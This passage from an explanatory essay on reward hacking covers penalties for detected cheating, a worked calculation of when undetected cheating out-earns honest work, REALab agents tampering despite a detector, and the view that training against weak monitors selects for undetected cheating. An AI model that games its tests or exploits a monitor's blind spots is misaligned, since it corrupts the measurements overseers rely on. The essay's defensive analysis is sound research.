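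A penalty for detected hacking works only if it is large enough and the detector is good enough. A small penalty for pressing the button made little difference to Metoyer's agents, but a larger one restored their learning. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for undetected cheating and −1 for detected cheating. If it is caught with probability $d$, its average reward for cheating is $1-2d$. When honest work gets 0.6, cheating has the higher average reward only if $d$ is below 20%. On an impossible task, where honest work gets nothing, that threshold rises to 50%. Giving an honest report that the task is broken a reward of 0.6 would bring the threshold back to 20%, which is one reason to reward such reports, as OpenAI says it increasingly does.

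The detector's average success rate can be misleading. If it catches most kinds of cheating 90% of the time but one kind only 5% of the time, that kind is still worth 0.9, and training will favour it. In REALab, the detector caught every case of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. Yet agents that trained with its penalty tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes the detector missed it. The ordinary learner tampered in 78% of episodes. The small increase may be chance, but the penalty clearly didn't solve the problem.

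Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system and combining any penalty with a training method that doesn't reward undetected tampering. *MONA* compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one detector out of training. But if they keep retraining flagged models until one passes, they gradually select for models that the detector misses.

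Developers can also try to limit what a model learns from the reward hacking they fail to prevent. During training, they tell the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting, so it has less reason to learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. In their study of production training, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour that followed reward hacking, even though the model went on exploiting its tests. The method may therefore keep reward hacking from leading to other misbehaviour, but it leaves the measurement as unreliable as before. A cancer AI that learned to rewrite its counter with permission would still not have cured anyone, and its developers would have to rely on it to stop when they withdrew that permission.
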